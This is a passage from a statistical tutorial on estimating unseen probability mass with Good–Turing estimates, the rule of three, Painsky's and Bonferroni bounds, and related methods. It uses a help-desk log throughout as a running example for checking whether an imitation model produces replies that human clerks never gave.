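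For a data set of 506 house records with no repetitions, Roos and colleagues find with 95% confidence that the sample covers at most 11% of the probability, so the unseen probability M is at least 89%. Kalai and Vempala's later method would give a lower bound of about 82%. For 10,000 records with no repetitions, the two lower bounds are about 97.5% and 95.9%, respectively.

The advantage disappears as repetitions accumulate. Roos and colleagues applied their method to 17 standard machine-learning data sets and could limit the coverage to less than 20% in 11 of them. But for a set of 2,385 internet advertisements with 441 repetitions, the limit was 99%, which barely constrains M. They expect the Good–Turing bounds to be preferable for large samples with many repetitions. The help desk's log is such a sample, with 9,000 repetitions if it contains 1,000 different replies.

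### Percentage points and proportions

The intervals above bound the additive error (the error in percentage points), which can be small even when an estimate is several times too large. Relative error, |estimate/M − 1|, is the error as a proportion of M, and it matters more if a later calculation multiplies M.

Good–Turing's additive error shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows, but Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that this is a weak guarantee because M itself shrinks to zero. The additive error of an estimator that always returns zero would also shrink to zero, even though its relative error is always 100%.

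Ohannessian and Dahleh showed that the Good–Turing estimate of M, the total unseen probability, can't guarantee a small relative error. Their counterexample is a geometric distribution. As Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate it, the estimate is zero with at least some fixed positive probability at arbitrarily large sample sizes, although M is positive.

No other estimator can guarantee it either. Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian prove this in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. They start with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then split each one after the first between two actions, giving a quarter of it to one action and three quarters to the other. The statistician knows all of this except which action in each pair has the larger share.

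Suppose a sample contains every action above a level with total probability L, one of the two actions at that level, and nothing rarer. Each level has half the probability of the one before, so the rarer levels also total L. M is L plus the probability of the action missing from the pair. If the sampled action of the pair has the larger share, M is 1.25L. If it has the smaller share, M is 1.75L. The sample is the same in both cases, so an estimator must give the same answer, which will be off by at least a sixth of M in at least one of them.

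Repeating the choice at each level produces a single distribution on which a given estimator fails at infinitely many sample sizes. The failures in the proof are rare. Mossel and Ohannessian guarantee a probability of only about 2 in 10,000 for the ambiguous kind of sample, though they say they didn't try hard to improve their constants. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every distribution, but it doesn't imply that estimates of M are usually bad.

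More knowledge of the distribution can restore the guarantee. Mossel and Ohannessian show that a statistician who knows that the probabilities fall by an exactly constant factor can do this by estimating that factor from the sample and calculating M from it. The statistician can then infer how likely the rare actions are from the common ones. Clerks' replies are unlikely to follow such an exact formula.

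### Tails heavy enough for relative accuracy

Good–Turing requires less knowledge than that. Its relative error shrinks to zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the sample grows. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove this under the further condition that the expected number of doubletons doesn't grow faster than that of singletons, and Mossel and Ohannessian say that this further condition can be relaxed. A geometric distribution fails the condition on singletons, because their expected number stays bounded however many records there are.

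Ohannessian and Dahleh earlier proved relative accuracy for heavy tails that roughly follow a power law. In such a distribution, the number of actions with probability at least x grows roughly as x^(−α) as x becomes small, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, lowering x by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of actions by about ten. Ben-Hamou and colleagues extended the result to some lighter tails, including one in which the probability of the j-th action is proportional to q^√j for some q below 1. These probabilities still fall more slowly than those of any geometric distribution.

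Convergence can be slow: under a power-law tail, the relative error shrinks at about the rate n^(−α/2), according to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018). Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the engineers can estimate α by dividing the number of singletons by the number of different actions. If the help desk's log contains 1,000 different replies, that gives 300/1,000, or 0.30. A second estimate divides 2·N2 by the number of replies that occur at least twice, which gives 200/700, or 0.29. The two estimates are close, as they would be under a power law.

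With α = 0.3, a hundredfold increase in records would only halve the relative error. It would also reduce M from 3% to about 0.12%, so the error in percentage points would shrink much more.

The help desk estimate is already reasonably accurate in relative terms. Its relative standard error is about √(N1 + 2·N2)/N1, or 7.5%, so it should be within about 15% of M at 95% confidence. With three singletons and one doubleton, the same formula gives 75%, and the normal approximation used for the confidence interval would no longer be reliable.

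The engineers cannot confirm from a finite log that singletons will keep accumulating. If clerks have only a few thousand possible replies, the log will eventually contain nearly all of them several times, and the singletons will run out. The tail conditions describe what would happen as the sample kept growing, so the engineers have to judge from the counts whether their own log resembles that case.

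With enough fresh data, the engineers can estimate M to within a given relative error without assuming anything about the tail. They could record fresh replies until 100 of them are not in the log, which would put the relative error at about 20% with 95% confidence. That takes about 3,300 fresh replies if M is 3%, and about two million if M is 0.005%, as it can be for the ten buttons.

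## The rule of three and bounds on single actions

An upper limit on M covers all the missing replies together, but an engineer may care about only one of them. Suppose the engineers write down "a clerk pays the refund into their own account" before anyone opens the help desk's log, then search the 10,000 records and find no such case.

Let θ be the probability that a reply is a theft of this kind. The chance that n independent replies include no theft is (1 − θ)^n. If clerks stole once in 1,000 replies, a log of 10,000 would contain no theft only about once in 22,000 logs, so the empty search is strong evidence against a rate that high. If they stole once in a million replies, 99% of logs would contain no theft, and the search says almost nothing. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which the chance of an empty search falls to 5%:

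(1 − θ)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n, which is the rule of three. For the help desk, it gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the probability of theft.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They give it for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples it is a little too high. With 20 records it gives 15%, while the exact equation gives 13.9%.

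For a chance of error α other than 5%, the limit is −ln(α)/n, which is 4.6/n at 99% confidence. The event can also be a class of replies, such as "any reply that reveals another customer's address". The limit then applies to the total probability of the class, however many replies it contains.

### The Bayesian answer

As with the intervals for M, the 95% is a rate over repeated logs, not a probability about θ. To get a probability for θ, the engineers need a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about θ before the search.

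Laplace's rule of succession uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n replies with no theft, the probability that the next one is a theft is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01% for the help desk. The same prior and data give a 95% probability that θ is below about 3/(n + 1). This bound is almost the same as the rule of three, but the agreement depends on the prior.

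*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior matters when the count is zero. Priors meant to express ignorance usually lead to similar answers, but not with a zero count. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform one, would lower the help desk's limit from 0.03% to about 0.019%, and other priors of the same family can bring it as close to zero as one likes. The uniform prior also gives θ an even chance of being above 50%, which is implausible for theft by clerks.

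Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, 167 patients had received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

They also warn against using an upper limit as if it were a cautious estimate. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare metabolic disorders without a positive result when Smith's daughter tested positive. Using the upper limit, 3/13,000, as the false positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. This understates the risk, because their best estimate of the rate, 1/14,000, gives about 5%.

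The help desk's limit is similarly lenient. An imitator that steals once in 4,000 replies has a theft rate of 0.025%, below the 0.03% limit, so the engineers can't use the rule of three to reject it, even if clerks never steal.

### Choosing the event without looking at the log

The formula (1 − θ)^n holds only if the event could have appeared in the log. The engineers therefore have to choose the event without using the log, which is the condition people break most easily.

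For a smaller log of 1,000 replies, all different, the Good–Turing estimate of M is 100%, and Kalai and Vempala's lower limit puts M above 86% at 95% confidence. An engineer could wrongly conclude that M is at most 0.3% by defining the event as "a reply that isn't in the log" and counting zero occurrences in 1,000 records.

The misapplied rule fails because no reply in a log can be absent from that log. The count of absent replies is therefore zero whether M is 1% or 99%, so it is no evidence about M. The rule of three does work when a held-out sample contains no replies new to the log, because held-out replies can be new.

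The same mistake can occur with a single reply. Suppose clerks choose evenly among 200 replies, so that each has a probability of 0.5%, and the log again has 1,000 records. If the engineers choose a reply before looking at the log, it will be missing from fewer than one log in 100, and they will wrongly bound its probability at 0.3% only in those logs. But about 74% of logs are missing at least one of the 200 replies. If the engineers search the log for a missing reply and then apply the rule of three to it, their bound will be wrong in all of those logs.

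A method can keep the chance of stating any wrong limit below 5% across all logs, including those with nothing missing. But no adjustment can make a limit reliable in just the logs where a reply is missing. In this example, any limit below 0.5% is wrong every time the engineers state it. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, cites a general result of this kind by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli.

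### A harmful class found in the imitator's outputs

Engineers often learn what to worry about by reading the imitator's output. Suppose they find that it sometimes threatens to close a customer's account. They define a class of threatening replies, search the 10,000 records, find none, and write down 0.03% as the upper bound on how often human clerks send such replies.

The engineers haven't chosen this class independently of the log, because they chose it in response to an imitator that learned from the log. If clerks make many kinds of rude reply, each rarely, the log will contain some kinds and lack others, and an imitator may produce both. Engineers who know the log will recognise the kinds it contains as things clerks do and flag the rest as strange, so the classes they flag will tend to have a count of zero. Even engineers who have never opened the log are reacting to outputs it helped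 to shape. In either case, (1 − θ)^n is no longer the probability that a search of the log finds no example of the class.

The engineers can fix this by writing down the definition of the class first, then counting its members in human replies that neither they nor the imitator have used. If 2,000 fresh replies contain no threat, the limit is 0.15%. Lowering it back to 0.03% takes 10,000 fresh replies with no threats. If the fresh replies contain one threat, the limit rises from 3/m to about 4.7/m, where m is the number of fresh replies. If the engineers refine the definition after seeing the fresh replies, they need another batch.

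A list made beforehand can save some of this work. Suppose the company had a rule book with 20 forbidden classes, including threats, before it collected the log. The engineers can allow each class a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. The chance of a wrong limit for any of the 20 is then at most 5%, and each class that is absent from the log has a limit of −ln(0.0025)/n, or about 6/n. For the help desk that is 0.06%. Because the limits hold for all 20 classes at once, the limit for threats is valid even though the imitator's outputs drew attention to them.

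### A limit for every unseen action at once

The engineers may want one limit that covers every reply missing from the log, including replies nobody has thought of. They then need a number T such that, with 95% confidence, even the most probable missing reply has a probability of at most T.

If k actions are possible, the method for the rule book extends to all of them. Each action gets a chance of error of α/k, and the limit becomes

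T = −ln(α/k)/n.

Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. For the ten-button interface with 10,000 presses, it gives a limit of 0.053%. For free-text replies, the limit is 0.10% if clerks choose from 1,450 replies and 0.17% if they choose from a million. The limit grows slowly with k, but the engineers have to know k or a maximum for it.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn that dividing α by the number of missing actions, which is usually far smaller than k, breaks the guarantee because the choice of events again depends on the log. In the example with 200 equally likely replies, a log with one missing reply would give that reply a limit of 0.3%, although its probability is 0.5%.

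The engineers don't need k because probabilities add up to one. At most 1,000 replies can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, even if clerks have a million replies to choose from. McAllester and Schapire use this fact in a proof in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000). With n records, fewer than n actions can have a probability above 1/n, so correcting for n actions is enough. Their formula, 2·ln(n/α)/n, limits the probability of every unseen reply at the help desk to 0.24%.

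### Painsky's bound

Painsky gets a tighter limit, also without k. His argument starts from the largest unseen probability, which is hard to analyse directly, and replaces it with something that is never smaller. For any r of at least 1, let

M_r = the sum of p(a)^r over all unseen actions a.

One term in this sum is the largest unseen probability raised to the power r. The r-th root of M_r, called the r-norm of the unseen probabilities, is therefore at least as large as the largest of them. It equals M when r = 1 and approaches the largest unseen probability as r grows. If the unseen probabilities were 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%, the norm would be 0.10% for r = 1, 0.062% for r = 2 and almost exactly 0.05% for r = 11.

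The average of M_r over all possible logs is easy to write down, since action a is missing with probability (1 − p(a))^n:

E[M_r] = Σ p(a)^r (1 − p(a))^n.

The engineers don't know p, so Painsky looks for the distribution that makes this average as large as possible. Each term equals p(a) multiplied by p(a)^(r−1)(1 − p(a))^n. Because the p(a) add up to one, the sum is a weighted average of the second factor, and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. That value occurs at the probability

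q = (r − 1)/(n + r − 1).

So E[M_r] is at most q^(r−1)(1 − q)^n for every human distribution, and this bound does not depend on k. The worst case, which reaches the bound, is people choosing evenly among 1/q actions.

The last step is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its average. Dividing the worst-case average by α and taking the r-th root gives

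T = [q^(r−1)(1 − q)^n / α]^(1/r).

This holds for every r, so the engineers can use whichever r gives the smallest T. That choice depends only on n and α, not on what the log contains. For 10,000 records at 95% confidence, T is 2.7% at r = 2, 0.16% at r = 5, 0.099% at r = 11 and 0.117% at r = 20. The smallest T, about 9.9/n, is roughly three times the limit for one action named in advance.

This figure is simple to check. At the best r, q equals T, and the formula reduces to T = (1 − T)^n/α. If clerks chose evenly among about 1,009 replies, each reply would have a probability of 0.0991% and would be missing from a log of 10,000 with a probability of about 0.00005. On average, 0.05 of the 1,009 replies would be missing, which matches the 5% chance of error.

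The same example shows that the bound is almost as tight as possible in the worst case. With about 1,011 equally likely replies, 5% of logs would be missing at least one, so no limit that depends only on n can go below about 0.0989%. A lower limit may hold for people whose habits are less even, but the engineers can't tell this from n alone. Bonferroni is tighter, and therefore preferable, if fewer than about 1,000 actions are possible.

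Painsky applies the bound to a cancer report from New Zealand's Ministry of Health. In 2006 there were 58 new cases among Māori women under 30. The report distinguished 75 types of cancer, 37 of which appeared among those cases. For each of the 38 types that didn't appear, the Bonferroni limit is 12.6% of cases and Painsky's is 8.9%. Painsky's limit also doesn't depend on the number of types, which he notes is really much larger than 75. A single type named in advance and then found to be absent would have a limit of about 5%.

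Adding these limits together may not give a useful limit on the total probability of the unseen actions, because thirty-eight types at 8.9% each come to 338%.

A small total probability of unseen actions also doesn't mean that each one is negligible. Colombi and colleagues simulated ecological surveys meant to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. One rule stopped the survey when the estimated coverage, the share belonging to species already seen, reached 99%. In most of the communities without a long tail of rare species, this rule nearly always stopped before finding every wanted species. In one such community, it missed about 10% of them. Rules based on the largest probability of any unseen species kept the chance of stopping too early within 5%.

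The help desk's engineers could plan their data collection the same way. To be 95% confident that the log contains every reply clerks make at least once in 1,000 times, they need about 9,900 records. For replies made at least once in 10,000 times, they need about 122,000.

The two kinds of limit describe the missing replies better together than alone. For example, if M is 3% and no missing reply has a probability above 0.099%, at least 31 of the replies clerks might give must be missing from the log.

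Painsky's argument requires each record to contain exactly one action, because otherwise the probabilities needn't add up to one. If the engineers log whole conversations, a single record may show a clerk apologising, asking for a receipt and refunding the money. Colombi and colleagues prove that when a record can contain any number of actions, no useful limit can depend on n alone. For example, if enough different actions each occur in half of all conversations, a log of any given size will probably miss some of them.

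They solve this by using the average number of actions per record, which the engineers can estimate from the log. If that average were known to be three, the limit for 10,000 conversations would be about 0.109%, only slightly above Painsky's.

The table gives 95% upper limits for the help desk's log of 10,000 single replies.

| What the engineers want to limit | Bound that applies | Upper limit |
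|---|---|---|
| The total probability of all unseen replies, M | Good–Turing estimate plus a distribution-free margin | 7.6% |
| One reply or class chosen without using the log, and absent from it | Rule of three, 3/n | 0.03% |
| Every unseen reply at once | Painsky's bound, or Bonferroni if fewer than about 1,000 replies are possible | 0.099% each (Painsky) |

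## What counts as one action and one independent observation

All the estimates so far are calculated from counts of replies, so they depend on which replies the engineers count as the same. They also rely on the 10,000 records being independent draws from one distribution. A mistake about either can change the estimates far more than a better formula would.

### Grouping replies into actions

Suppose the engineers got the running figure of 300 singletons by grouping replies that differ only in wording into paraphrase clusters. They could have grouped the same 10,000 replies more finely or more coarsely, with results like these invented ones.

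| Grouping | Different groups in the log | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 9,400 | 9,100 | 91% |
| Paraphrase clusters | 1,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Broad intents, such as "refund" or "ask for a receipt" | 15 | 1 | 0.01% |
| One group, "a reply" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Merging two groups can never raise M. If the log contains both groups or neither, M stays the same. If it contains only one, the merged group counts as seen, and M falls by the probability of the missing group. The number of singletons can't rise either, because a merged group has exactly one record only if one of its parts had one record and the other had none.

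The imitator's unseen mass W falls in the same way. If all actions are in a single group, M and W are both zero, so every imitator passes the check. Treating each exact string as a separate action is hardly more useful, because nearly every reply then counts as unseen, whether sensible or abusive.

A grouping between these extremes can still hide actions that never appear in the log. For example, the intent "refund" covers both a refund to the customer and a refund to the clerk's own account. Because the log has thousands of honest refunds, theft would count as a seen action, and an imitator that stole in a fifth of its replies could pass the check. The engineers should therefore separate replies whose consequences differ, however similar the wording, and merge replies whose differences don't matter.

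Sorting 10,000 replies by hand is tedious, and automatic grouping introduces its own errors. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* while estimating how many useful prompt instructions their sampling had missed. For each of five benchmarks, they drew 180 short instructions and grouped them by word overlap, which is the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. When they required an overlap of at least 0.5, nearly every instruction formed its own group, and the Good–Turing estimate stayed near 100%. When they required only 0.25, the same instructions gave finite estimates of the total number of possible instructions, from about 191 for one benchmark to about 550 for another.

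Grouping by words puts many paraphrases in separate groups. For example, "We'll send your money back" and "You will get a refund" have no words in common. This inflates the number of singletons, so Spangher and colleagues treat their curves as upper bounds on novelty. Grouping by words can also merge opposites. "I can refund your order today" and "I can't refund your order today" have an overlap of 0.71, which is enough to group them together even under the stricter rule. When this happens, the estimate may be too low.

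Good–Turing also assumes that the groups don't depend on the sample. A clustering program that learns its groups from the log breaks this assumption, because it sets the boundaries using the same replies that Good–Turing counts. A held-out count avoids this problem if the engineers freeze both the clustering program and the log before they look at any fresh replies.

### Actions on a continuous scale

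If the action is a steering angle measured precisely enough, no driver repeats one. Every record is then a singleton, so M is 100% however much data the engineers collect.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) replaces "not in the sample" with "not near anything in the sample". It defines the missing mass as the probability that a new observation lands farther than a chosen distance r from every sample point. The Good–Turing estimate becomes the share of sample points that are farther than r from all the others.

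If the five recorded angles are 1.0, 1.2, 2.0, 3.5 and 3.6 degrees, then with r = 0.5 only 2.0 is isolated, and the estimate is 20%. With r = 0.15, 1.0 and 1.2 are also isolated, and the estimate is 60%. With r = 1, no angle is isolated, and the estimate is zero. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of r, just as it depends on the choice of groups for replies. The right r depends on the consequences of a difference in angle, since half a degree matters more on a motorway than in a car park.

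The bias is still between 0 and 1/n, but the known guarantees are weaker. Maurer proves that the root mean square error is at most √(7/n), which is 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 records. His 95% margin is about 7.8 points, compared with 5.1 for separate categories, and his 99% margin is about 17 points. He doesn't know whether any bound grows more slowly as the required confidence rises.

To get only an upper limit, he goes through the records in order and counts those that are farther than r from every earlier one. If he counts only 10 of 10,000 records, his inequality limits the missing mass to about 0.29% with 95% confidence. The method suits cases where the missing mass is very small. In other cases it can overestimate badly, because early records have few earlier ones to be close to and so are often counted.

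These results concern the missing mass of the log the engineers have. The average missing mass over all logs of the same length is harder to estimate, and no estimator of it works for every distribution. Maurer's counterexample spreads almost all the probability evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and puts the rest at the centre. Two random points on the surface are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while the centre is exactly 1 from every point on the surface. When r is 1.2 and the sample misses the centre, almost every new observation is more than r from every sampled point, so the missing mass is close to 100%. If the sample includes the centre, every point lies within r of it, so the missing mass is zero.

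The centre's probability can be set so that half of all samples include it, which makes the average missing mass about 50%. But a sample that misses the centre looks just like one from a distribution with no central point, for which the average is nearly 100%. No calculation on such a sample can distinguish the two distributions. In the worst case, any estimator therefore has a root mean square error of at least nearly 25 percentage points, however large the sample.

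This problem arises only when many sample points are far from one another but all near some common point, which cannot happen in low dimensions. There can be at most two such points on a line and five in a plane, but in D dimensions the limit can grow as fast as 3^D. Maurer shows that the variance of the missing mass depends on how many such points the sample is likely to contain. The problem may therefore still be manageable for a robot with 20 joints if its operators' movements follow only a few patterns.

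### Actions with too few examples

An imitator can learn little more from one record of an action than from none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends M to include actions with few records. It adds up the probability of every category with fewer than τ records, where τ is a chosen threshold. The sum equals M when τ = 1.

Good–Turing estimates extend to any threshold τ. The total probability of actions with fewer than τ records is roughly the share of the log made up of actions that occur between one and τ times. For the help desk with τ = 2, the 300 records of replies that occur once and the 200 records of replies that occur twice make up 5% of the log. This estimates the total probability of unseen replies (3%) and replies seen once (2%).

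Pal and colleagues report that categories with fewer than five records held about 95% of the probability, both for finely divided states of wearable motion sensors and for diagnosis codes in 275 hospital admissions. This agreement is weak evidence for their conclusion that the measure is general, because the percentage depends on how finely one divides the states, and they themselves show that finer divisions raise it. The percentage also depends on how it is calculated. They use each category's share of the sample as its probability, so categories with no records get a probability of zero. Their method would change the help desk figure from 5% to 3%.

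One of their sensor data sets contains 1,533 five-second windows, but these are far from 1,533 independent observations. They come from just two people, and a new window starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data.

### Many records from one person

Suppose 20 clerks supplied the 10,000 records, 500 each, and one of them offered a discount 40 times although no colleague did. Removing one of those 40 records leaves 39 others, so the Good–Turing estimate never counts the offer as new. This is correct if future records come from the same 20 clerks, but it makes the estimate too low for a newly hired clerk, who may have habits that nobody in the log shares.

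For that question, the engineers should remove all of one clerk's records at once, count the replies in them that no other clerk made, and repeat this for each clerk. The result can't be lower than 3%, since a reply that occurs only once in the log is new under either method. It will also be less certain, because it is based on only 20 clerks.

In their study of prompt instructions, Spangher and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty can be large. For one benchmark, they estimated from pooled data that there were 337 possible instructions in total. Leaving out one sampling run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. When they resampled whole runs instead of single instructions, the lower limit on the total fell to 23, and the lower limit on the Good–Turing estimate fell to zero.

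The error is even larger for the rule of three, whose 0.03% limit on theft assumes 10,000 independent replies. But if some clerks steal and others never do, the log holds only 20 independent observations of whether a clerk steals, one per clerk. The 95% limit is then 13.9%, and it applies to the share of clerks who would steal at least once in 500 replies.

### Actions that follow one another

Dependence can also come from order. Suppose clerks paste in the previous reply nine times out of ten and otherwise pick a new one at random from a million equally likely replies. A log of 10,000 replies then contains only about 1,000 fresh picks, so M is about 99.9%. But a reply is a singleton only if it and the next reply were both fresh picks, which happens about 1% of the time, so the Good–Turing estimate is about 1%.

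Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, study this failure in Markov chains, sequences in which each item depends on the past only through the item before it. They show that the error stays above a fixed size however long the log grows, as long as the number of possible actions is large compared with the length of the log.

The leave-one-out test fails here because a removed record usually has a copy next to it. Pananjady and colleagues therefore leave out a window of records. For each record, they ignore all records fewer than a chosen number of places away and check whether the same action occurs in the rest. Their estimate is the share of records whose action doesn't occur there. If the window contains only the record itself, the method is ordinary Good–Turing. Ignoring everything within about 100 places would bring the estimate for the pasted replies close to the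 true 99.9%.

The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the sequence's starting point stops affecting where it is. With a suitable window, the mean squared error is proportional to the mixing time divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can improve on that rate for all such sequences. The effective sample size is therefore n divided by the mixing time. For the pasted replies, the mixing time is between 5 and 20 steps, so 10,000 records are equivalent to between 500 and 2,000 independent ones.

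Dependence between observations doesn't always do such damage. When Pananjady and colleagues tested the method on stretches of *A Tale of Two Cities*, every window size they tried gave a similar error, even though words in a novel clearly depend on each other. M fell from about 45% for stretches of 600 words to about 10% for 19,200. The sticky chains are hard because an observation often repeats the one before it, which seldom happens with words in prose. Engineers can check for this problem by comparing how often a reply recurs within a few places of itself with how often it recurs in the rest of the log.

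### Many actions in one record

A record of a whole conversation or robot trajectory can contain several actions. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) estimates the expected number of new actions in the next record. If p_j is the probability that a record contains action j, this expected number is the sum of p_j over all the actions that haven't occurred.

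Their estimate has the familiar form K1/n, where K1 is the number of actions that occur in exactly one of the n records. It is the average number of actions that disappear from the log when one record is left out. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 200 different actions, of which 40 occur in only one conversation. The next conversation should contain 0.04 new actions on average. The estimate can exceed one. From the genomes of 20 Yoruba people, Ayed and colleagues estimated that another person's genome would add about 88 new variants in the regions studied. With 40 genomes, the estimate fell to about 27.

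The expected number of new actions per conversation is an upper bound on the probability that a conversation contains at least one. If the average conversation contains 0.04 new actions, at most 4% of conversations can contain any. The share may be much smaller, since the new actions may all have come from a few very odd conversations.

The mean squared error of the estimate is at most about 2/n times the average number of actions per record. With three actions per conversation and 1,000 conversations, the root mean square error is at most 0.08 new actions. Ayed and colleagues also give an interval that holds for every sample size and every set of action probabilities. Its lower margin depends on how many actions occur in exactly one record and how many in exactly two, and its upper margin depends on the total number of different actions. If 20 actions occur in exactly two conversations,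 the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.14 new actions per conversation.

The interval assumes that actions occur independently within a record, for example that a refund is no more likely in a conversation where the clerk asked for a receipt. This isn't true of real conversations, and the interval may be too narrow when unusual actions tend to occur together, because the variance calculation relies on independence. The estimate itself doesn't need this assumption, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related.

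### New actions and new situations

So far the log has covered one kind of request. If it covers many, the engineers should record each action with its situation, because a reply that is normal for a suspected fraud may never occur for a refund request. Ignoring the situation merges groups, which can lower M but never raise it. For example, if clerks threaten to close accounts when they suspect fraud, the threat then counts as seen in every situation, and nobody notices when an imitator makes it to a customer who wants a refund.

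Once the engineers count pairs of situation and action, M has two parts:

M = P(unseen situation) + Σ P(s)·M_s.

The sum runs over the situations s in the log, P(s) is how often each arises, and M_s is the probability that a person in situation s does something the log doesn't record for that situation. Suppose 60 of the 300 singletons are the only record of their kind of request. Removing one of these also removes its situation from the log, while removing any of the other 240 doesn't. The estimate of 3% therefore divides into 0.6% for unseen situations and 2.4% for unseen replies in familiar ones.

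New actions keep appearing in familiar situations for a long time. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this for text in *Forking*, where the preceding tokens are the situation and the next token is the action. Among two-token contexts that occurred in the training data, the share of next tokens that had never followed that context fell roughly as the number of occurrences to the power −0.23. If one context had occurred a hundred times as often as another, its share of new next tokens was still about a third as large.

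Yu and colleagues also found that repeated training on the same text can make models with an added lookup table for short token sequences worse at predicting these new continuations. The same model without the table improved. This supports the earlier concern that many passes over a small log can shrink an imitator's reserve too far, though the effect depends on the model's design.

In an unseen situation the log offers no direct evidence about what people do, and one mistake can lead to others. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, limit the resulting loss for tasks with |S| possible situations and H steps. Their learner has N demonstrations and, in each situation it has seen, copies the demonstrators' recorded frequencies. On average its total reward falls short of theirs by at most a constant times

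|S|H² log N / N.

The missing mass of situations explains most of this formula. If the demonstrators reach a situation with probability x at a given step, it is missing from all N demonstrations at that step with probability (1 − x)^N. It therefore adds x(1 − x)^N, at most about 0.37/N, to the expected missing mass. Over |S| situations, the total is at most about 0.37|S|/N. The learner can reach a missing situation at any of H steps and may then earn no reward for the remaining steps, up to H of them, which gives |S|H²/N. The extra factor of log N covers demonstrators who don't always act the same way in the same situation.

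Doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss, while doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every learner has a loss of at least the order of |S|H²/N on some task, where |S| is the number of states, H is the length of the task and N is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do during the task.

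The number of possible actions doesn't appear in the formula, even though this learner never takes an unseen action in a familiar situation. Averaged over the logs it could have received, copying the action in a randomly chosen record is like asking a demonstrator, so omitting rare actions doesn't lower expected reward. This holds only for a learner that copies frequencies exactly. A neural network that assigns probability to unseen actions can also lose reward in situations the demonstrators visited thousands of times.

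### Pooling situations

M averages the M_s, weighted by how often each situation arises, so a rare situation hardly affects it. Suppose 99 kinds of request each have an M_s of 2%, and the hundredth, closing a dead relative's account, makes up 1% of requests and has an M_s of 60%. The pooled M is about 2.6%. A system that handled these closures would work where the log misses most of what clerks do, but an engineer who saw only the pooled figure would think the log covers clerks' behaviour well.

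Estimating each situation separately reveals the problem, but the estimates are less precise. The log contains only about 100 bereavement requests, so if clerks took a harmful action in none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on its probability there, a hundred times the limit for the whole log. The engineers could get more records by combining bereavement requests with similar ones, but they would then be assuming that clerks behave alike in both. More demonstrations of bereavement requests would make the estimate more precise without that assumption.

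### When people's circumstances change

Every bound on M describes the people and conditions that produced the log. Suppose the company gives clerks a button that sends money to any account, or starts paying them a bonus for each refund they refuse. Some replies that were almost impossible last month then become easy or profitable. The old log still gives a valid bound on how often clerks used to do things it doesn't contain, but the engineers want to know how often clerks do them now.

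After the change, M, the probability of the unseen replies, can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one set of replies. If that distance is 0.1, M could rise from 3% to 13%. Records from before the change contain no information about the distance, so adding another 100,000 of them wouldn't help.

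A held-out count works only if the fresh replies come from after the change. If 25 of the first 500 replies under the bonus scheme are missing from the old log, M is now about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.3% to 7.3%. The engineers would also have to restart the count they use for the rule of three. If none of 500 replies under the bonus scheme is a theft, the 95% upper bound on the theft rate is 0.6%, regardless of how many honest replies clerks made under the old scheme.

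## Comparing the imitator's unseen probability with the human bound

The engineers can now bound the human missing mass M and know the assumptions behind those bounds. To check an imitator, they also need W, the probability that the imitator assigns to the same missing replies. The comparison takes five steps.

1. Fix the rules for which replies count as the same action, before looking at the imitator's output.
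2. List every action in the log. If the help desk's log contains 1,000 paraphrase clusters, the list has 1,000 entries.
3. Find W. Either add up the imitator's probabilities for the listed actions and subtract the total from 1, or sample replies from the imitator and count those not on the list.
4. Calculate an interval for M from the log's singletons or from fresh human replies.
5. Compare W with the interval.

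Both totals must refer to the same list. If the engineers train the imitator on extra records but calculate M for the original 10,000, they should also measure W against the original 10,000.

### Finding W

Subtraction works well when the imitator chooses from a short menu. If the imitator assigns a total probability of 99% to the nine used buttons of the ten-button interface, then W is 1%.

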